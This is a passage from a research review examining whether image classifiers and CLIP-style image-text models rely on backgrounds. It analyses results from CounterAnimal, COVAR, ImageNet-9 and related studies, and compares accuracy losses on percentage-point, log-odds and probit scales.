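Bersch and colleagues checked whether accuracy fell because distant objects were also smaller, nearer the edge or more roughly cut out. They tested 18 such properties and found almost no relation to distance. The strongest candidate, the area of the object's bounding box, could account for 0.4 points of the 14.5-point fall.

They then fitted regressions that controlled for placement, size, and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. The slope stayed negative in all 35 models but shrank to about two thirds of its original size in the typical model. The average fall from nearest to farthest decreased from 14.5 to 9.9 points. Part of the raw decline therefore comes from hard objects appearing more often at large distances. In another sample of 30,000 composites, controlling for visible breaks in brightness and colour along the object's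 outline changed the slope by less than 1%.

The test could also be circular, since it uses distances derived from classifiers to test classifiers. If a model's own last layer had produced the effect, its accuracy should fall more steeply with its own distances than with other models' distances. Among the eight tested models that had helped define the distance, only ResNet-101 showed a large difference. Its distances also produced steep falls in the other models, so they don't seem to fit ResNet-101 in particular. Bersch and colleagues also built distances from three networks that had learned without labels, adding a trained last layer to each, and found that accuracy fell by an average of 12 points.

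When Bersch and colleagues instead ranked classes by how similar their photographs looked, accuracy fell and then recovered, ending about 2 points above where it began. Measuring distance in steps through the WordNet hierarchy also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline is therefore specific to distances between the features that classifiers use to tell classes apart. The decline is also an average over scenes. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance, and these backgrounds were more often human settings than natural ones.

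### Object evidence that does not reach the answer

When both cues are present, a classifier may detect the object and still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues looked for such cases in ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 patches and classifies it using a separate vector that summarizes them. They applied the last layer to each patch, much as Karjauv did with grid positions. In 14.1% of the composites, this gave the correct object class for at least 20 patches, but the model's final prediction was wrong. The correct class was among the model's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases, and usually ranked second.

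A simple rule corrected 41% of these errors and raised accuracy by 5.7 points, while making 456 correct answers wrong. It replaced the first guess with the second when the two scores were close, the classes were far apart and the patches supporting the second guess formed a tighter cluster. Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

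These cases made up about a third of ViT-B/16's errors, a fifth of ViT-L/16's and a tenth of ViT-S/16's. The small model more often failed to detect the object at all, which fits the claim that larger networks read objects better. But most of the drop in accuracy with distance came from composites where few or no patches yielded the object's label. Bersch and colleagues do not establish why the evidence is lost.

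### Reading a background and relying on it

Much of the case so far rests on images without an object, where a classifier can use only the background. Critics can object that it may ignore the background when the object is visible.

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks know this problem well. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a network's internal features. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that a successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but altering those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, altering them changed the answer, although a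 probe could recover little about the count.

Background-only accuracy is better evidence than a probe in one respect, because the answer comes from the classifier itself. The objection still holds, since removing the object may change how the classifier treats the rest of the image. Karjauv's measurements give the objection some support. In the five classifiers, covering the background changed the share of object positions with the correct label by less than 2 points, so the classifiers hardly needed the background at those positions, even though they could partly read it.

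The natural reply is to test on composites, which keep the object in view. On Li's second set of photographs, mean accuracy was 57.7% on the easiest pairing and 14 points lower on the hardest. The slopes in ImageNet-OOC1k support the same point for all 35 models. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on ImageNet-9 classified about 35% of images correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the same object was on a random background. Some of those errors may come from the pasting, so the network probably needed the background for fewer than 35% of the images.

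Strong networks also use context in retrieval, where the task is to find matching images of an object. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports that ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, kept only 66% of its accuracy when given the object's pixels alone. The paper attributes this to the network's deep layers, where the features at the object's position already combine information from much of the image. But blanking out the surroundings also produces an unusual image, which could account for part of the loss.

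The composites show that classifiers use backgrounds when an object is visible, but not that the models that read backgrounds best use them most. Bersch and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite, at least in percentage points. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 points across 21 models from families that were not used to define the distance. Twelve of these were BEiT and ConvNeXt models, which read backgrounds best. The average fall was 17.2 points for six ResNet and EfficientNet models that were also not used to define the distance. The smaller fall is consistent with either of the first two views.

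## The case that scale alone does not free image-text models from backgrounds

On the third view, image-text models such as CLIP still use backgrounds because they learn from captions to connect an object's name with its usual scene. These models often train on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web, which should include many more objects in unusual places, such as polar bears on grass, than ImageNet does. If enough data and parameters could make a classifier stop using backgrounds, these models should be among the first to do so.

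### How captions can teach the scene

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. During training, CLIP compares every image in a batch with every caption in the batch. *LeVLJEPA* gives the loss that training reduces. If vᵢ is the list for image i and tⱼ the list for caption j, both scaled to length 1, then image i contributes

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(vᵢ · tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · tⱼ / τ) ]

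The dot product vᵢ · tⱼ measures the similarity of image i and caption j. The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is low when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. CLIP also calculates this loss for matching each caption to its image, and averages the two. It classifies images using the same similarity, with a sentence such as "A photo of ice bear." for each class.

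Suppose a picture shows a polar bear on snow and its caption mentions only the bear. Few of the other captions in the batch belong to snowy pictures, so the snow alone rules most of them out. A network can therefore reduce the loss by associating the words "polar bear" with either the snow or the bear. Pictures of polar bears in zoos would weaken the association with snow, but only if there were enough of them.

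Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, made the argument precise for a very simple case. Each image-caption pair has a label y of +1 or −1, an object feature with mean y and standard deviation σ, and a background feature with mean ma and standard deviation s. Here m is the strength of the background signal, and a equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. They assumed that p is close to 1, that s is smaller than σ, and that m is at least (σ² + 2)/2. They proved that a model with linear encoders, trained on a simplified form of CLIP's loss, will then very probably misclassify at least a share 1 − Φ(κ) of the images whose background conflicts with the object, apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and

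κ = (σ² + 2 − 2mp) / √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2mp − 1)²s²]

As p approaches 1, the condition on m makes the numerator zero or negative, so the model gets at least half of these images wrong. With σ = 1, s = 0.5, m = 2 and p almost 1, κ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%. The theorem shows that matching images with captions does not by itself prevent a model from relying on backgrounds. But it assumes a strong and almost perfectly reliable background cue, and it does not cover how the error changes with model size.

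Wang and colleagues tested whether image-text models rely less on the background when captions name it separately. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine classes in which each class has its own background colour 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour. When the colours changed at test time, neither kind of caption gave a meaningful advantage over ordinary training with class labels.

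### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues' main evidence is CounterAnimal, a dataset of real photographs with nothing pasted in. They searched iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, for animals among ImageNet's classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed by hand any photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, that showed several classes, or in which something else largely hid the animal. They then sorted the rest into 14 types of background, such as water, grass, snow and sky.

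Next, they ran a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on the photographs and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. This gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

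Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common, but they chose them by one model's accuracy, not by frequency. For polar bears, the easy background is also the more common one. For bighorn sheep, the easy background is grass and the hard one is rock, although these sheep live on rocky slopes. Choosing backgrounds this way also exaggerates the drop in accuracy for the model used, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Its drop was 30.2 points, the largest of any model they tested. They therefore left out ViT-B/32 when they compared model sizes and LAION-400M when they compared datasets.

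The table shows some of their results. H and bigG are larger versions of ViT than L. The number in a dataset's name is roughly how many image-caption pairs it contains. The makers of DataComp and DFN filtered out poor pairs. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, shows how much the log-odds of a correct answer fall.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Fall in log-odds |
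|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0.88 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.86 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 0.79 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 0.73 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 0.74 |
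| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 0.62 |

Larger models had smaller drops in percentage points. With LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for the base model to 10.6 for bigG, so Wang and colleagues' own results count against the claim that size makes no difference. Training on five times as many image-text pairs, by moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, reduced the drop much less, from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. OpenAI's versions of these models had smaller drops than either LAION version, though they were trained on only about 400 million pairs.

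An older result also suggests that a large dataset is not enough to free a model from backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of composite images that show water birds and land birds against both water and land. CLIP's accuracy on water birds fell from 88.3% on water backgrounds to 70.1% on land backgrounds. CLIPpy, a variant trained on 12 million image-text pairs, was less sensitive to the background, but it also differed from CLIP in design.

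Better data helped as much as a much larger model. ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B had a smaller drop than bigG trained on LAION-2B, even though DataComp-1B has about half as many image-text pairs. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that filtering data is a promising way to reduce reliance on backgrounds.

Most of these differences shrink when accuracy is measured in log-odds. From ViT-B/16 to bigG, the drop in accuracy between the easy and hard groups nearly halves in percentage points but shrinks by only about 15% in log-odds. Of OpenAI's models, the larger has the smaller drop in points but the larger drop in log-odds. Training ViT-L/14 on DFN-2B, a filtered dataset, instead of LAION-2B does not reduce the drop in log-odds. Much of what looks like less reliance on backgrounds could therefore be higher accuracy in general. Wang and colleagues corrected for this differently. They compared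 each model's accuracy on the hard group with the accuracy expected from its easy-group result and the trend across models, and report that their conclusions about size and data quality still held.

### The comparison with ImageNet-trained models

The project page still has the paper's first title, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, and states that models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP. The paper's later version limits this claim to the kind of backgrounds in CounterAnimal. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lost 14.4 to 20.9. The ImageNet-trained model also did better on log-odds.

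Wang and colleagues deliberately used a CLIP model's errors to choose the photographs in the hard group. They argued that earlier test sets, built around the errors of ImageNet-trained models, had made CLIP look more robust than it was. But their own dataset has the opposite bias, so this comparison cannot establish which kind of training leads to less reliance on backgrounds overall.

They also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two systems from 2023 that connect an image encoder to a language model. Their accuracy fell by 8.3 and 10.0 points, but they recognized fewer than half of the animals in the easy group, even though they only had to choose among 20 names. Their small drops are therefore hard to compare with those of CLIP. We also can't tell from two systems of about the same size what happens as such systems grow.

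### How much of the drop comes from the background

If backgrounds cause the drop on CounterAnimal, removing them from every photograph should make the two groups equally easy to classify. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They used a segmentation network to divide each photograph into regions. For each region, they replaced everything else with grey, cropped the picture around the region and enlarged the crop to full size. They chose the region for which CLIP gave the correct label its highest probability, and recorded CLIP's answer for it.

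On the untouched photographs, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 15.0 points lower on the hard group than on the easy one. On the cut-outs it scored 8.5 points lower, so more than half of the difference remained without the background. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that backgrounds contribute to the drop but might not be its main cause. For example, a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so it has a different shape from one standing in water.

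Using the correct label to choose a region gives the model help it would not have in practice, but this hardly affected the comparison between the groups. When Rubinstein and colleagues instead chose regions by the confidence of several CLIP models, the difference was 8.8 points. The quality of the cut-outs mattered more, since a less accurate segmentation method left a difference of 12.7 points even with the correct label.

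The change was much smaller with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole picture together with a mask marking the object. Its drop shrank from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is a weaker test because AlphaCLIP can still use the background. The grey cut-outs are also an imperfect test, because cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing the scene. That would help the hard group more if its animals were smaller to begin with, so some of the 6.5 points that disappeared may be due to the animals' larger size rather than the missing background.

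Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, got a lower estimate by tracing CLIP's errors to parts of the photograph. Their method groups similar image patches into clusters, blocks the network's attention to one cluster at a time, and measures the drop in similarity between the image and the predicted label. An error counts as background-driven if the clusters that produce the largest drops lie mainly in the background.

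A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. These background-driven errors affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point gap in error rate. Much more often, CLIP attended to the animal but confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

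This method probably misses some of the background's effect. If CLIP mistakes a polar bear on grass for another kind of bear, the bear's own shape may support the wrong label. The error then counts as object-driven, even if snow behind the same bear would have led CLIP to the right answer. The masking test captures this kind of effect, which may be one reason it gives a larger estimate.

The original claim still holds in part. Every CLIP model tested, whatever its size or training data, did worse on the hard photographs, and backgrounds account for some of the loss. The size of the drop doesn't measure background reliance, because much of it may come from poses, distances and similar species. The trend with model size doesn't measure it either, because a larger model might lose less accuracy by being better at recognizing flying flamingos. Researchers still use CounterAnimal to study bias.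 *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the datasets for testing ways to remove unwanted associations from a model.

### Larger models on controlled backgrounds

Other tests support the claim that larger image-text models are more accurate when cues are misleading. Rubinstein and colleagues report that OpenAI's CLIP scored 81.1% on MIXED-RAND with a ResNet-50 and 91.9% with the larger ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 72.9% with the ResNet-50 and 83.6% with the ViT-L/14. The two models differ in architecture as well as size.

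*From What to How* (2025) measured how reliably CLIP models with several sizes of ViT rank real images of a class above distractors, which are images with features that CLIP or other classifiers wrongly associate with the class. Larger models consistently did better, but they were also better at ranking real images above those of unrelated classes, so the improvement may reflect better recognition in general. The misleading features also included things other than backgrounds.

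Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate background errors from other errors with COVAR, a dataset of edited images. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives, and used an image-editing model to place the objects in 20 kinds of scene, from beaches to kitchens. This produced 33,000 images. Further edits to the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation brought the total to 396,000. They tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models. SigLIP is a variant of CLIP trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not.

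The table gives results for the images in which only the background changed. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attributed to the background.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background-driven errors (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
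| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 |

With the training data held fixed, the larger models were more accurate but made background-driven errors about as often. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points from ViT-L/14 to bigG, while background-driven errors stayed at 6.8% of all images. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to its ViT-L/14, and background-driven errors again barely changed. The larger models gained accuracy by making fewer errors of other kinds. This is the most direct evidence for the third view, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude from it that scaling alone cannot solve the problem.

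They also conclude that curated data reduces background reliance, but their figures support this only in part. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models trained on DataComp-1B made fewer background-driven errors than those trained on OpenAI's data, by 1.2 and 1.5 points, but the ViT-B/32 model made 3.1 points more. The two ViT-B/32 models also differed slightly in image resolution, so data may not be the only cause.

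Object size affected the share of errors driven by the background much more than model size or data did. When the object took up less of the image, that share rose from 17.8% to 32.7% for bigG and from 15.7% to 30.2% for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. Models, including the largest, seem to rely more on the background when the object is smaller.

COVAR depends on automatic tools at several stages. The image editor may have altered the objects as well as the scenes. The method for attributing errors also has the same limitation on COVAR as on CounterAnimal. If larger models more often use the scene to decide between two similar objects, the table would not show it.

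### Changing the training objective

CLIP and SigLIP learn by telling matching captions from wrong ones, and this comparison might teach them to use the scene. *LeVLJEPA* tests an alternative without wrong captions, in which the image network learns to predict the list of numbers that represents an image's caption, and the text network learns to predict the list that represents a caption's image. All three models used a ViT-B/16, trained on the same 92 million image-caption pairs, and processed the same number of examples. The table gives their results on ImageNet-9 after a new nine-class output layer was trained for each.

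| Objective | ORIGINAL (%) | MIXED-SAME (%) | MIXED-RAND (%) | ORIGINAL to MIXED-SAME (points) | ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND (points) | BG-Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |

LeVLJEPA lost the least accuracy on both kinds of composite, which the paper interprets as lower sensitivity to backgrounds. The BG-Gap gives little support for this. SigLIP's gap is slightly smaller than LeVLJEPA's, so LeVLJEPA's whole advantage over SigLIP comes from losing less when an object is pasted onto a background of its own class. LeVLJEPA's gap is 0.8 points smaller than CLIP's, but each gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Removing the wrong captions from training therefore made no clear difference to how much the class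 of the background mattered.

All three gaps are close to the 12.6 and 13.0 points of the best networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on ImageNet-9's classes alone. Pretraining on 92 million captioned pictures did not bring the gap much below that level. The new output layers may be part of the reason, because they were trained on ORIGINAL photographs, in which the scene usually fits the object. An output layer trained on such photographs can learn to use both object and scene, even if the image network represents them separately.

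## Whether a smaller accuracy loss means less use of the background

Under the first two views, the BG-Gap should shrink as classifiers improve, but only under the first would this be because they use the background less. A simple model with two numbers shows why we cannot tell from the gap alone which view is right.

### How the gap can shrink while the background counts for as much

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from the object and from the background. Let f be what the object contributes to the log-odds of a correct answer, and b what a matching background contributes. On MIXED-SAME the log-odds are f + b. On MIXED-RAND, where the background favours no class on average, they are f. Log-odds of x correspond to an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so

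BG-Gap = 1 / (1 + e^−(f + b)) − 1 / (1 + e^−f)

The table gives three made-up cases.

| Object evidence f | Background evidence b | Matching background (%) | Random background (%) | BG-Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 70.1 | 56.2 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 95.3 | 2.8 |

Only the object evidence changes between the first two rows. In both, a matching background multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by e^0.6, or about 1.8, but the gap is 85% smaller in the second row. In the third row, the background counts for 50% more than in the first two, but the gap is still only a fifth of its size in the first row.

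This happens because the curve relating accuracy to log-odds is steepest at 50% accuracy and flattens towards 0% and 100%. If b is small, the gap at accuracy p is roughly b × p × (1 − p). The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%, so the same background evidence changes about a fifth as many answers at 95% as at 50%.

Whether the classifier in the second row relies less on backgrounds than the one in the first depends on what we mean by reliance. An unhelpful scene now makes it get 2 more answers in 100 wrong instead of 14, which is a real improvement for someone who wants to use it. But someone who wants to know what it has learned would see no change, because b is the same. This distinction matters in practice when objects are hard to see. If an insect is tiny or half hidden, f might fall back to 0.25, and the gap would return to 13.8 points. This is consistent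 with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that even the largest CLIP models make a larger share of background-driven errors when the object is small.

### ImageNet-9 on four scales

The two-number model can be applied to the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested. MobileNet-v3, the least accurate on ImageNet, scored 69.7% on MIXED-SAME and 56.1% on MIXED-RAND. DPN-92, the most accurate, scored 85.4% and 77.6%. Their log-odds differences are

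MobileNet-v3: ln(69.7 / 30.3) − ln(56.1 / 43.9) = 0.83 − 0.25 = 0.59

DPN-92: ln(85.4 / 14.6) − ln(77.6 / 22.4) = 1.77 − 1.24 = 0.52

(Both differences are calculated from the unrounded logarithms, so they differ by 0.01 from those calculated from the rounded figures.) The table compares the two accuracies on four scales for these networks and the eight others. Xiao and colleagues reported the gap in points, and the other three columns are calculated from their accuracies. Relative loss is the gap divided by accuracy on MIXED-SAME. The error ratio is the error rate on MIXED-RAND divided by the error rate on MIXED-SAME. Within each group, the networks are listed from least to most accurate.

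| Network | Training data | BG-Gap (points) | Relative loss (%) | Error ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 13.6 | 19.5 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 11.9 | 14.9 | 1.59 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| WRN-50x2 | ImageNet | 8.7 | 10.6 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 7.8 | 9.1 | 1.53 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 22.0 | 28.9 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
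| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 17.3 | 20.0 | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 14.3 | 15.9 | 2.42 | 1.06 |
| WRN-50x2 | IN-9L | 12.6 | 13.9 | 2.34 | 1.00 |
| VGG16-BN | IN-9L | 13.0 | 14.3 | 2.44 | 1.05 |

From MobileNet-v3 to DPN-92, the gap shrinks by 5.8 percentage points, or 43%, and the relative loss falls by more than half. But the log-odds difference falls by only 11%, and the error ratio rises slightly. If DPN-92 had kept its score on random backgrounds but gained as much in log-odds from a matching background as MobileNet-v3 did, its gap would have been 8.6 points. Better object recognition alone would therefore account for 5.0 of the 5.8 points.

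The networks trained on IN-9L fit the second view even more closely. Their gaps fall from 22.0 points for AlexNet to about 13 for the best two, while the log-odds differences stay between 1.00 and 1.06. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.07, so they vary no more than we would expect by chance.

ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is an exception. Its log-odds difference of 0.37 is about three standard errors below MobileNet-v3's, so changing the scale does not remove its advantage. But this is only weak evidence for the first view, because WRN-50x2 and DPN-92 are more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50 and have larger log-odds differences.

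Each scale rests on a different assumption about what a background does. Comparing losses in percentage points makes sense if an unhelpful background causes any classifier to lose the same share of all images. Relative loss makes sense if it causes errors on a fixed share of the images that the classifier would otherwise get right. Neither corrects for the flattening of the curve near 100%, so both tend to favour accurate networks. The error ratio makes sense if a matching background corrects a fixed share of the classifier's errors. By this measure, a matching background corrected a net 31% of MobileNet-v3's errors and 35% of DPN-92's. The error ratio tends to favour weak networks, since it rises with accuracy even when b is constant. With the same b as MobileNet-v3, DPN-92 would have had a ratio of 1.62, higher than its actual 1.53.

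Log-odds suit our question best because they separate object evidence from background evidence if the two are additive. Using them also assumes that one pair of numbers can describe a whole test set, which is doubtful when some images are much harder than others. Suppose f is 3 for half the images and −1 for the rest, and a matching background adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of every image. Accuracy is then 74.1% with matching backgrounds and 61.1% with random ones, and the log-odds difference calculated from these averages is only 0.60. A network could therefore appear to use the background less when its use hasn't changed and its object evidence has only become more uneven across images.

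Five networks trained on ImageNet are too few to establish a trend on any of these scales. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the size of the background effect is −0.7 in points, −0.5 in log-odds and +0.2 for the error ratio. If we treat the test sets as separate samples, DPN-92's advantage over MobileNet-v3 is about four standard errors in points and less than one in log-odds. The second view explains the fall in the gap without any change in b, but a modest fall in b would also fit these results.

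The comparison between the two training sets is clearer. ResNet-50's log-odds difference is 0.37 when trained on ImageNet and 1.06 when trained on IN-9L. The ImageNet network chooses among more possible answers, which may again explain part of the gap. The three image-text models in *LeVLJEPA* have differences of 0.85 to 0.94, so they gain nearly as much from a matching background, in log-odds, as the networks trained on IN-9L.

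### Classifiers with accuracy near 50%

The hardest-pairing study is more favorable to the first view. On the second set of photographs, 13 of the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check had average accuracies between 40% and 60%, where the curve is steep and nearly straight. Measuring the loss in percentage points or in log-odds should therefore give similar results, and the ceiling at 100% is less likely to explain the trend.

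Li published each classifier's accuracy over all 64 combinations of object and background and on the hardest pairing. The log-odds and correlations that follow are this report's calculations from those accuracies, not Li's. Losses are measured from the average over all combinations, not from the random pairings. The table shows eight of the 14 classifiers.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | All combinations (%) | Hardest pairing (%) | Loss (points) | Error ratio | Fall in log-odds |
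|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 67.6 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16 | 73.4 | 49.6 | 38.5 | 11.1 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| LeViT-128S | 76.5 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 9.3 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| Antialiased ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 48.6 | 41.9 | 6.7 | 1.13 | 0.27 |
| XCiT-S24 | 82.6 | 49.9 | 47.0 | 2.9 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| ReXNet-R 2.0x | 82.6 | 55.0 | 47.7 | 7.3 | 1.16 | 0.29 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 85.8 | 59.1 | 54.1 | 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.20 |
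| EVA Giant | 88.9 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 4.4 | 1.10 | 0.18 |

More accurate classifiers still lose less when the loss is measured in log-odds. The seven classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy lost 8.4 points on average (0.36 in log-odds), and the seven with the highest lost 3.9 points (0.16), so the effect of hard backgrounds more than halves on both scales. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the fall in log-odds is about −0.85. On the first set of photographs, with 18 classifiers, it is −0.96. Both are slightly stronger than the correlations of −0.80 and −0.91 that Li found for the fall in points. Even the error ratio, which tends to favour weak classifiers, has correlations with ImageNet accuracy of about −0.60 and −0.76 on the two sets.

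Some pairs of classifiers can be compared without choosing a scale. VGG-16 and XCiT-S24 start from almost the same accuracy, 49.6% and 49.9%, but end at 38.5% and 47.0%, so VGG-16 lost more on any scale where higher accuracy counts as better.

The weaker classifiers also gained more from helpful backgrounds. On the easiest pairing, MobileNetV3-Small was 12.9 points above its average and EVA Giant only 4.0. The log-odds rose from the hardest pairing to the easiest by an average of 0.78 for the seven classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy and 0.38 for the other seven. If all the classifiers relied equally on the background, the two groups should have had similar increases.

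This is the best evidence so far against the strict form of the second view, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that an average near 50% can include objects that a classifier nearly always recognizes. If the strong classifiers were close to 100% on airplanes, which account for much of the drop, the 100% ceiling could still explain part of their advantage. Applying the same conversion to each object separately would test this, but it would require each classifier's accuracy on each object.

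The other weakness is that Li chose one pairing for all classifiers, using the average effect in points across the selection half. Classifiers that react strongly to backgrounds influence this average more, so the chosen pairing may be closer to the worst case for weak classifiers than for strong ones. That would make the strong ones look less sensitive than they are. Airplane on building and truck on sea were part of the hardest pairing in all 200 ways Li divided the classifiers, so this problem probably has little effect on the two most important combinations. The background chosen for cars varied more.

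One possible reason the trend survives in Li's study but mostly disappears on ImageNet-9 is the range of accuracy. On Li's second set, the five classifiers with ImageNet accuracy below 77% fell by 0.35 to 0.45 in log-odds, with no clear trend among them, while the seven above 82% fell by 0.06 to 0.29. The most accurate of Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-trained networks reaches only 80.0%, so these networks may mostly lie in the range where the effect does not yet shrink. The studies also measure different things, since Xiao and colleagues compared matching backgrounds with random ones and Li compared average backgrounds with hard ones. Testing Li's stronger classifiers on ImageNet-9 would show which difference explains the disagreement.

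Results from other datasets are mixed. On ImageNet-OOC1k, Bersch and colleagues' models looked somewhat more alike when accuracy loss was measured in log-odds rather than percentage points. On CounterAnimal, the same change removed most of the apparent advantage of larger CLIP models.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have also studied how accuracy on unfamiliar images depends on accuracy on familiar ones. They call test images in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models on pairs of test sets, one of each kind, and plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line".

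The lines are much straighter on a probit scale than in percentages. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0 at 50%, 1 at about 84% and 2 at about 98%, so it stretches differences near 100% much as log-odds do.

However, the two scales give different results at very high accuracy. Suppose a weak classifier falls from 70% to about 56% when the background changes. For a classifier at 97%, the same shift in log-odds would lower accuracy by 2.3 points, and the same shift in probits would lower it by 3.5 points. In Xiao and colleagues' results, the background effect falls from MobileNet-v3 to DPN-92 by about 19% in probits and 11% in log-odds, although neither fall is clearly larger than sampling error.

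One of the straightest lines comes from ImageNet-V2, a second set of ImageNet test images collected by closely following the original procedure. Across 219 models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in probit accuracy. In experiments with CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it only along the line. This suggests that models with higher accuracy on familiar images will also be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, by a predictable amount.

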